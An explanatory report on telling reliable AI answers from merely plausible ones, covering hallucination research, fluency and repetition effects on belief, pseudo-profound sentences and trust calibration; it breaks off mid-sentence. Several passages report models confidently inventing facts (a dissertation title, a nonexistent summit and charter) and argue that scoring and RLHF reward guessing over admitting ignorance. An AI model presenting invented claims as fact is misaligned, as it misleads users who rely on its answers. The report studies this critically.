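# Telling Wise and Reliable AI Answers from Merely Plausible Ones

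## What plausible, true, reliable and wise mean

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations. Developers then train it further to answer as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are assistants of this kind, and people ask them medical, legal and personal questions every day. Their answers are nearly always clear and well organised, even when they are false. Readers who want to know which answers to trust face the old problem of judging a speaker on matters they cannot easily check. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this problem.

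In May 2025 the computer scientist Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. That sounds like a dissertation in his field, but the title and year are wrong (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Asked the same question, DeepSeek and Llama each gave yet another title, year and university.

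The other answer is to someone who wants his car washed. The car wash is 50 metres from his home, and he asks whether to drive or walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces one assistant's reply, which said it is "definitely faster and more convenient to walk" and listed reasons why driving so short a distance is inefficient. The reasons are true enough of travelling 50 metres, but the advice is useless because the car stays at home. The question comes from an online post whose author tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) all four recommended walking. One can call the recommendation a plain error, since the correct answer is "drive", but a fact-checker who went through the reply sentence by sentence would find little else to correct.

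### Four words and how they come apart

An answer is plausible if it seems true to a given reader from the text alone. Plausibility depends on the reader, so the invented dissertation title is plausible to a stranger but plainly wrong to Kalai. It also depends on style, because people treat how easy a statement feels to read (which psychologists call processing fluency) as a sign that it is true. A statement is true if things are as it describes them, no matter who reads it.

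An answer is reliable if it comes from a source or process that is right at a high, known rate on questions of that kind. The rate must be known because readers have no grounds yet for relying on a source whose record nobody has measured, even if the source is excellent. An answer is wise if it shows good judgement about what matters and what to do in a particular person's situation, including about the limits of one's own knowledge. Theories of wisdom differ a good deal, but this definition is enough for this report.

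True statements can be implausible. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A reader abroad who last followed British politics in the spring would have found DeepSeek's answer plausible and thought the correct one was a mistake.

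A source that is right nineteen times in twenty is reliable by most people's standards, but one in twenty of its answers will still be wrong. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately. Most models gave the right figure for how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, but on 4 August Gemini gave 12,210. Full Fact's checkers worked out that Gemini had taken a running total of 14,526 arrivals and subtracted July's 2,316. The subtraction was correct, but the running total included 1 August, so the result covered one day too many.

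A process that is unreliable on a question can still answer it correctly. TRT Haber reports that several models, asked when England last won a major football trophy, gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the source is reliable.

An answer can be unwise even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a man who has had chest pain since the morning asks which antacid works fastest. An assistant could rank the antacids correctly but leave out what he most needs to know, even though he didn't ask, which is that chest pain may be a heart attack and he should get urgent medical help.

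### How a language model produces an answer

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the longest, pretraining, the model processes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually followed more probable. To write, the finished model calculates these probabilities, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure compares sentences only with other text, so it doesn't check whether they are true.

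After pretraining, developers train the model on example conversations so that it follows a question with a helpful reply rather than, say, more questions. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developers adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. Raters can only reward truth they recognise. They also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, so RLHF can favour invented answers over admissions of ignorance.

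The car wash question shows how learning from text can lead to bad advice. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a test on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The experimenters placed the car wash 100 metres away and measured how much more probable "walk" was than "drive" as the final word. In six of the seven models, "walk" was more probable in all six wordings of the question. When the experimenters hid or contradicted the distance, the probabilities shifted towards "drive" in every model. Changing the stated goal had smaller effects, in no consistent direction. As the distance grew, the preference for walking fell along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. Presumably the models had learned the common association between short distances and walking, and it outweighed the fact that the car has to be at the car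 wash.

It is tempting to blame false answers on false statements in the training text. These must contribute, but Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if the text contained none. Their argument compares writing with sorting. Take a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random plausible errors, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Then

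err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of errors in what the model writes and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and the threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text, taken together over all the statements above the threshold; the authors argue that it is small after pretraining. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than to be right (each person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones), so |V|/|E| is small too. What remains is that a model errs in writing at roughly twice the rate at which it errs in sorting, or more.

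Sorting correct answers from incorrect ones is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Such errors are hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

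The proof applies only to a model that fits its training text well and has not yet been trained as an assistant. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a poor model of language. So the proof leaves open whether a finished assistant must invent things. A stronger theorem by Xu and colleagues (2024), which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises, holds that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input. A reader cannot work out from this theorem how often a model will hallucinate on his own inputs.

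Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive later training because of the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are training it to guess.

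Models are often right mainly because much of their training text is true and repeats well-established facts in many wordings, so a model that predicts the text well will reproduce them. Later training also helps. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and related methods reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Researchers from University College London and UNESCO gave 33 models 600 questions on climate science, and the leading models typically got about 90% right on most of the question sets. On the hardest set, which asked how confident climate scientists are in particular findings, the flagship models scored about 78%, according to the Russian report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026).

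Some scholars think that this record makes the models look better than they are. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. He and his colleagues had 50 people and six models rate the credibility of news sources. The models' ratings were often similar to the people's, but the models justified theirs by following patterns of wording, while the people drew on outside facts and experience. He uses the term "epistemia" for when an observer cannot tell simulated knowledge from knowledge and mistakes plausibility for truth.

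His warning about readers is sound, but his claim that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place" is harder to accept as it stands. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that activity inside a model carries information about whether its answer is correct, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models estimate their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false questions. In any case, reliability, as defined above, is how often a source is right, and people can measure that without settling whether the source understands anything.

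### How often leading models err

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. On the other 32% of questions, it may have answered wrongly, been partly right or declined to answer. The test also has a net score, in which right and wrong answers cancel out, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model gave false answers to about 22% of the questions.

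The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. This means that when it didn't answer correctly, it almost always declined or gave a partial answer, not that 96% of its answers were right.

These questions are hard, and the models have improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, in which the best accuracy was 39%. GPT-5, one of the two models that reached it, had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the gain from 39% to 68% probably understates the progress.

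Everyday questions are not always safer. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports that the think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on UK elections and found factual errors in 34.1% of the responses. Some gave the wrong date for election day. This figure counts responses containing any error, and the services varied a good deal, so it is not directly comparable to a score on short factual questions.

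Error rates also depend on whether a model may abstain. On *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions from the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction to guess, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested. Readers can learn very little from a percentage unless they also know the test, the kind of question and the rule on abstaining.

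### Whether a machine wrote the text

People often confuse whether a text can be trusted with whether a machine wrote it. A model's paraphrase of a true news story is still true, and people have always been able to write false stories. Someone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that a machine wrote the answer, but this does not tell them whether it is right.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, measured judgements of source and authenticity separately. On their platform, JudgeGPT, participants read short news items and set one slider from certainly machine to certainly human and another from certainly fake to certainly legitimate. The 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements on items from news outlets, misinformation databases and six language models. They gave machine-written and human-written items almost the same source scores (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations,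 well within chance), and the authenticity scores also overlapped almost completely. People who reported more familiarity with fake news did somewhat better on both judgements, with correlations of 0.35 for source and 0.29 for authenticity.

The result needs some caution. About 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgements divided in the same way, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The six models, which include GPT-4o, are also old. The reported numbers are inconsistent too, because the paper states that each participant judged at least five items, which would require more than 5,000 judgements, more than it reports. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), an earlier paper from the same team, reports the same two correlations to two decimal places from only 918 judgements, so the later figures may not be independent confirmation.

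The study is also limited as a guide to how people read chatbot answers, because Loth and colleagues checked the machine-written items for factual consistency beforehand to keep hallucinations out of the comparison. It addresses whether people recognise machine prose and how legitimate a news item looks to them, but not whether they would notice an invented dissertation title.

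## Why fluent text feels true and vague text feels deep

A stranger who reads the invented title of Kalai's dissertation has nothing to compare it with, so he has to judge it by how it reads. Psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1970s and found that a statement can seem truer for reasons unrelated to its content, such as the person having encountered it before.

### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

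The usual explanation is processing fluency. Testing it requires changing how easily a statement reads without changing its words, which Reber and Schwarz (1999) did with colour in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half the statements named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance predicts, and the easier ones significantly more often.

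The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, an easy statement picked at random would seem truer than a hard one about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. After pooling their results with previously published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

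Repetition has a larger effect, and the evidence for it is much better. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments, which Hasher and colleagues published in 1977. People rated the validity of true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, they rated some of the same statements again, mixed with new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

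*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak or negative results were underrepresented, probably in part because some were never published. After correcting for this, the team found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), so a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60 times in 100. Many studies had not published all the figures needed for the calculation, so the team had to estimate them. Using extreme values instead gave results between 0.35 and 0.44. The effect varies a good deal from study to study, so 0.37 is an average over quite different situations.

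According to Ye and colleagues' review of earlier work, the effect persists even when people are paid to be accurate or know enough to reject the statement. It does not reliably appear for wildly implausible statements or for headlines phrased as questions. Labelling a claim as disputed by fact-checkers did little to prevent the effect, while labelling it "false" removed it. Their own analysis suggests that what happens when people first encounter a statement matters most. If that carries over to chatbots, the best time for readers to ask whether an answer is true is when they first read it, because a week later part of it will feel familiar.

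Psychologists disagree about why repetition makes a statement seem true. On the fluency account, a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. On the referential account, the first reading strengthens the links between the statement's ideas in memory, and people judge the statement by how coherently those ideas are linked. Ye and colleagues treat the two accounts as compatible. Psychologists also disagree about what happens when a reader already knows a statement is false. Fazio and colleagues proposed that people rely on fluency first and consult their knowledge only when fluency gives them no answer. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two experiments with 324 participants that support the opposite order. If people do consult their knowledge first, ease of reading should sway them most on the subjects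 they know least about, which are often the subjects they ask chatbots about.

These experiments changed the colour of short factual statements or how often people saw them, not the quality of the prose. The effect sizes above therefore don't measure how far good writing misleads people, though it is natural to expect a similar effect from a well-organised page of medical advice.

### Whether good prose still tells a reader anything

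Some argue that language models have made fluency worthless as a sign of truth. Writing clear, careful prose about a subject used to take knowledge and effort, so readers could treat such prose as a sign of both. A language model produces it easily whether or not the answer is right, so by this argument clear prose is no longer a sign of either.

The claim about the past is only partly true. Clear prose did take effort, but a copywriter or a confident crank could make that effort, and plenty of people who knew their subject wrote badly. Still, a weak sign can be worth using. People tend to find statements they know to be true easier to read than ones they know to be false, which is roughly what one would expect if ease and truth had gone together in their experience. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* gives a formal model in which giving repeated statements more credence makes a person's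 beliefs more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. This makes sense because such a source is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. The reasoning is weaker for chatbots, because their mistakes are often not random. All four assistants in the car wash test recommended walking, so a reader who asked each of them would have got the same bad advice four times.

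How much a sign is worth depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones. In the language of probability,

odds that a clear answer is right = odds that any answer is right × P(clear | right) / P(clear | wrong)

where P(clear | right) is the share of right answers that are clearly written, and P(clear | wrong) the share of wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of right answers from human writers are clear and 30% of wrong ones. A reader who starts at even odds should then put a clear answer at about 73% likely to be right. Now suppose that a language model writes clearly 99% of the time in both cases. The fraction is 1, and a reader who starts at even odds stays there.

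So the argument depends on the model's wrong answers being about as well written as its right ones, and many plainly are. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave Kalai a well-formed dissertation title, and nothing in the wording showed that any of the three was invented. Wording may sometimes offer a clue, since a model may hedge more when it is less likely to be right, but a hedged answer can be just as smooth as a confident one.

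Models are improving rapidly on factual tests, and as their fluent answers become right more often, trusting them will become more sensible. If a model is right 90% of the time on some kind of question, about 90% of its fluent answers to such questions will be right. But its rare clumsy answers will be right about as often, so the reader's confidence comes from the model's record and would be the same without looking at the prose. The improvement also doesn't help the reader pick out the 10% that are wrong. It may make them harder to spot, because someone who has read thirty good answers in a row has little reason to examine the next one.

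Polish may still have some value as a sign of accuracy on web pages and forums, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote the text. If good models write more and more of the polished text, and if they are more accurate than the average anonymous poster, then polished text will tend to be more accurate. That correlation would depend on who writes what, and it could reverse as soon as people used the same models to mass-produce propaganda or advertising.

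In their earlier paper on news items, Loth and colleagues call the problem the "fluency trap". Their participants rated text from GPT-4 at 0.20 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), while the next most human-seeming model scored 0.44. They hypothesize that fluency made the difference, but they did not measure how fluent the texts were. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scored 0.47, so newer models did not always seem more human.

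A reader's sense of what is plausible still has some use. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. On the same rough conversion as before, a true item would seem more accurate than a false one nearly 80 times in 100. In standard deviations, the difference is about three times the effect of repetition, though the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison. People also leaned toward doubt, as they were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news.

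Readers presumably judge news well because much false news clashes with what they already know, as a story about a politician's secret twin might. A language model produces its errors by the same process as its true statements, so the errors tend to resemble true statements in the respects a reader can check from memory. If a model gives 12,210 as a count of migrants and the right number is slightly different, the error won't strike the reader as absurd.

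Readers might learn to ignore fluency. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015), participants learned to treat easily read statements as more likely to be false, so the link people make between ease and truth is not fixed. They found it harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. Chatbot users need to learn that ease is not evidence for or against truth, but they rarely get the quick corrections that could teach them this.

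### Epistemia and the errors that readers miss

In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi makes clear that "epistemia", his term for mistaking plausibility for truth, is a flaw in how people interpret the models. It therefore differs from "hallucination". A model can hallucinate without fooling anyone, and a reader can accept a true answer merely because it sounds right. A reader who relies on a model because he has seen its error rate is not confusing plausibility with truth, however fluent the answer.

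His experiments mostly concern the models, however. Besides the ratings of news sources, he and his colleagues compared how people and models reason about moral dilemmas. The models used the vocabulary of care, duty and rights, and could write passable reasoning about how events might have gone otherwise. He thinks they were reproducing wording without deliberating. If he is right, readers could mistake that wording for deliberation, but finding out how often they do would require observing readers.

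Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, tried this on a small scale. The six authors, communication researchers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, were also the participants. One put questions to four chatbots and removed the chatbots' names from the answers, three evaluated the answers, and two analysed both the answers and the evaluations. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, although an overview in the paper lists Claude and Copilot instead of the last two. The first round had ten questions about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics, and the second had seven about everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's right to a refund. In both rounds, the evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The third round had six questions meant to mislead, many of them about things that do not exist, and the evaluators only had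 to report errors.

The chatbots made the kind of errors we would expect from the argument about fluency. Le Chat described the changes that a nonexistent "UNESCO Charter on AI Education" had introduced in May 2025. Gemini confirmed that an "AI & Democracy Summit" had taken place in Brussels, listed its outcomes and cited respectable sources on related topics. When asked how changes to the Portuguese health service affected patients, DeepSeek mixed in options from Spain and Australia.

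The evaluators missed a good deal, although they all knew the purpose of the experiment. Le Chat's plan for a mid-May trip to Japan included three cherry blossom festivals, with a note only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. The evaluators rarely objected to such misplaced information. They tended to treat many references as a sign of credibility without consistently checking whether the references existed or were relevant, and they rewarded dense, thorough-looking answers. They also confused the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when their comment was about its depth. For one answer about catching a train to a meeting, the three evaluators gave the lowest, middle and highest scores for relevance.

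One of the paper's key cases is less clear than the paper suggests. Gemini correctly answered that the UNESCO charter did not exist, then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The analysts call the list misleading speculation, and no evaluator reported it. But an evaluator who had read that there was no charter could reasonably have taken the list as background, so failing to report it doesn't necessarily mean that the prose deceived him.

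The study's design can't show that fluency caused the misses. For that, the researchers would have had to give people the same error in smooth and in clumsy prose and compare how many noticed. Three evaluators from one team are also too few to estimate how often people miss errors, and both evaluators and analysts reported an overwhelming workload, which could have made them careless. The study does closely describe educated people who were looking for errors but judged answers by how complete they looked. I would not expect casual users to be more careful, but the study did not test this.

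### Sentences that seem deep

When people ask chatbots for guidance on how to live, an answer can fail by having no definite meaning, as well as by being false. Psychologists call a sentence like this pseudo-profound if it seems deep.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, contrast two strings of words. "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" is a random selection of buzzwords in grammatical order. "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract" has the same words in no order, and nobody would take it for wisdom. Grammar leads readers to expect a meaning. If they can't find one, they may blame themselves and conclude that the thought is beyond them. Fluency and vagueness can work together in this way, because the sentence is easy to read as English while its vague words leave room for a hidden meaning.

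In the first of their four studies, 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated ten such sentences. The researchers took them from two websites that assemble sentences at random, one from words tweeted by the physician and author Deepak Chopra and the other from a list of New Age vocabulary. The scale was 1 (not at all profound), 2 (somewhat), 3 (fairly), 4 (definitely) and 5 (very profound). The mean rating was 2.6. About 27% of the students gave the ten sentences an average above 3, and only 18% an average below 2.

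The third study set vague sentences beside meaningful ones. Its 114 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, gave these mean ratings:

| Kind of sentence | Example | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mundane statements | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 |
| Random sentences and vague Chopra tweets | "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | 2.72 |
| Motivational quotations | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 |

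People could tell the difference, but they rated the vague sentences within a third of a point of the real quotations and far above the plain truths. In the second study, which compared the two kinds of vague sentence directly, Chopra's tweets scored 2.77 and the random sentences 2.46. People who rated one kind highly strongly tended to rate the other highly too (a correlation of 0.88). The researchers chose especially vague tweets and say that these do not represent his work.

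Ratings of this kind depend heavily on the scale. Only one of the five options means "not profound", so anyone who is unsure and picks an option near the middle has rated the sentence profound to some degree. The instructions also asked people to think about what each sentence might mean, which encourages them to find a meaning. Pennycook and colleagues conclude from a mean of 2.6 that the students largely failed to notice that the sentences were empty. Eight years later another team took an almost identical human mean, 2.56, as evidence that people see such sentences as *not* profound, because it is below the midpoint. Comparing kinds of sentence is more reliable than either interpretation, since all of them were rated on the same scale.

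Pennycook and colleagues consider two reasons people might find these vague sentences deep. Some people may see depth in everything, and others may fail to notice when it is missing. In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants gave even the mundane statements unusually high ratings, and they also rated the vague sentences higher, which supports the first explanation. To isolate the second, the researchers subtracted each person's rating of the vague sentences from their rating of the quotations. People with a larger gap did slightly better on a set of reasoning problems in the third study (a correlation of 0.23). In the fourth study, with 232 participants, the correlation was only 0.10, though it was 0.19 among those who did not know who Chopra was. Careful thinkers may therefore be better at telling the vague sentences from the quotations, but the advantage looks small.

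*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the same test on GPT-4 and several smaller models of the time. GPT-4 rated the pseudo-profound sentences 3.70 on average, while people rated them 2.56. Most of the other models also overrated them, but Tk-Instruct underrated nearly everything, including the real quotations. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference, but putting a few examples in the prompt lowered its ratings of the pseudo-profound sentences to the human level.

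GPT-4 had also rated the mundane statements and the quotations too high, by a similar amount. It may have been generous with ratings in general more than especially susceptible to nonsense, which would explain why a few examples corrected the problem. Llama 2 gave higher ratings with RLHF than without it, so training on human preferences may have contributed, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish that. All these models are long out of date, and their scores can't be applied to current assistants. The result is mainly a reason not to rely on a chatbot to judge whether a sentence is deep, unless someone has recently tested that chatbot on sentences known to be meaningless.

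### Three tests of content

Readers can test a sentence that feels deep, which is better than relying on the feeling. They can deny the sentence and see whether anything changes, restate it in plain words, and ask what it rules out. All three tests check whether the sentence's truth depends on what the world is like.

"Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" sounds just as deep as its denial, "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena", or as "Wholeness awakens infinite phenomena". It is hard to think of any observation that would favor one of the three over the others. Asked to restate the first sentence plainly, one reader might say "people who feel complete are less easily upset" and another "seen as a whole, the universe is at rest". These restatements are unrelated, and the original sentence gives no reason to prefer either.

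"A wet person does not fear the rain" does better. It means that someone who has already suffered a harm has little more to fear from it, which rules out the possibility that people who have been hurt become more cautious. "Once bitten, twice shy" says the opposite and is just as familiar. Proverbs often come in opposing pairs, so a wise-sounding opposite isn't enough to show that a proverb has content. The two must disagree about a real case, as these do. A man whose first business failed may start a second one recklessly or may never risk his savings again, and one can find out which is more common. The proverb therefore has content, although it may well be false.

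The third example is a koan, a saying or question that a Zen teacher gives a student to work on. The best known is Hakuin's question about the sound of one hand. It fails every test, because one can't deny a question, no plain restatement keeps its point, and it excludes nothing. But it is meant as an exercise rather than as information. Its value depends on what happens to the student who works at it under a teacher, much as the value of a piano scale depends on practising it. A reader can conclude from the tests that the koan makes no claim, and a Zen teacher would agree.

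The tests have two weaknesses. First, a reader may fail to restate a sentence because he lacks the background, as most people would with a sentence from a paper on algebraic topology. He should find out whether people in the field agree on what it means before he calls it empty. He should also try to restate it himself before he asks a chatbot, because the chatbot will readily produce a sensible-looking paraphrase of even a random sentence. Second, passing the tests shows only that there is something to check. The invented dissertation title passes easily because it is definite, can be denied, and rules out every other title.

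A more serious objection is that much poetry and scripture would fail this test. "Deep calleth unto deep", from Psalm 42, has no agreed plain restatement and rules out nothing one could name, yet readers have found meaning in it for centuries. If readers bring the meaning to the psalm, they can bring it to a random sentence too. The students in Waterloo who gave a 4 may then not have been mistaken, because they may have thought of something worthwhile while reading.

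I think this is right about the students, or some of them, and it limits what Pennycook's ratings can prove. But it doesn't make the two texts equal. The line from the psalm appears among others about waves breaking over a man who feels that God has forgotten him, and generations of commentary have narrowed how it can be read. A random sentence has no such context, so any reading is as good as any other. More importantly, the objection implies that the meaning comes from the reader. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife, gets a sentence like "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" and takes it to mean that he should go, then leaving was his own idea. He may be right to leave, but the chatbot has given him no additional reason to, and he should examine the idea as he would if it had come to him on a walk.

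## Trust calibration: does confidence follow correctness?

Most chatbot answers make definite claims, so the reader has to decide how much to trust them. Trust calibration is how well the reader's trust in answers matches how often they are right. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) build on an older model by Lee and See and distinguish two ways of getting this wrong. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its performance justifies, which leads readers to accept errors. Undertrust is relying on it less than that, so they discard good answers.

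A reader can have the right level of trust overall and still not know which answers are wrong. To identify them, he needs discrimination, the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones.

### Two measures

Suppose a reader writes down, for each answer, how likely he thinks it is to be right. To measure his calibration, we sort the answers into bins by that number (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare his average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, with larger bins counting for more:

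ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin and acc_b is the share of right answers in it. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The reader could start accepting answers at any level of confidence, and for each such level the curve shows what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones he would accept. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the reader had more confidence in the right one, with ties counting as half:

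AUC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (R × W)

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and a pair is "won" if the right answer got more confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. One reader is 90% confident in every answer. His ECE is 0, but his AUC is 0.5 because he treats all the answers alike. Another reader is 35% confident in every right answer and 15% confident in every wrong one. Her AUC is 1, but her ECE is 0.60 because she badly underrates the model. She is still much better off than he is. Once she learns how often the model is right, she can raise her confidence in the answers she had put at 35% and reject the rest. He already knows the model's error rate, but he can't use it to work out which tenth of the answers to reject.

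### What a reader's judgement adds

Suppose a reader gets 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. He accepts 855 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 8.6% of the answers he accepts are wrong. If he had accepted everything, 10% would have been wrong, so his judgement barely improves on the base rate. He also rejects 65 answers, 45 of which are right. He decides correctly 875 times, while someone who accepted every answer unread would do so 900 times.

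These acceptance rates are invented, but real ones can be close to them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If we treat accepting an answer as high confidence and rejecting it as low, those rates give an AUC of about 0.56, compared with 0.575 for the invented rates.

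Now suppose the model improves until 990 of the 1,000 answers are right, while the reader's judgement stays the same. He accepts about 940 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, so only 0.8% of what he accepts is wrong. But he decides correctly only about 94% of the time, and he would be right 99% of the time if he accepted everything. This is because he still rejects one right answer in twenty, and there are now very few wrong ones for him to catch.

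Counting decisions in this way treats a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose instead that the reader looks up the answers he doubts, and that looking them up always settles the matter. He then has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | If 900 of 1,000 are right | If 990 of 1,000 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 errors, no checks | 10 errors, no checks |
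| Check what seems doubtful | 80 errors, 65 checks | 8 errors, about 52 checks |
| Check everything | no errors, 1,000 checks | no errors, 1,000 checks |

With the weaker model, it is best to accept every answer if an error does less harm than the effort of about 3 checks, and to check every answer if an error does more harm than the effort of about 12. With the better model, these limits rise to about 26 and 119. If a check takes five minutes, 119 checks take about ten hours. Getting the length of a film wrong is far less serious than losing ten hours, but a wrong dose of a heart drug can be far more serious. So readers can accept a good model's answers when little is at stake, and should check even those that look perfectly sound when a lot is at stake. In between, they should check only the answers that look doubtful.

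Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the worry that people may stop checking AI's answers once it is accurate often enough. That would be reasonable for trivial questions, but the habit could spread to questions where an error has serious consequences.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, around the end of 2024, and 11% of those who used language models said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant trusted the information "100%" if it was fine to be wrong and "more like 70-80%" if it had to be correct. His behaviour may be sensible, but his description is odd, because an answer doesn't become less likely to be right when more depends on it. He should instead require more confidence before acting when the stakes are higher. Two other participants seem to have lost much of their trust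 during the survey, after reading one example of a hallucination. A single example shows that errors happen but not how often, so it is a poor reason for a large change in trust. These accounts are also self-reported, and people may check answers less than they say.

### What people infer from a model's explanation

The reader in the example had poor discrimination by assumption. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured it in 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. (The version was actually GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.)

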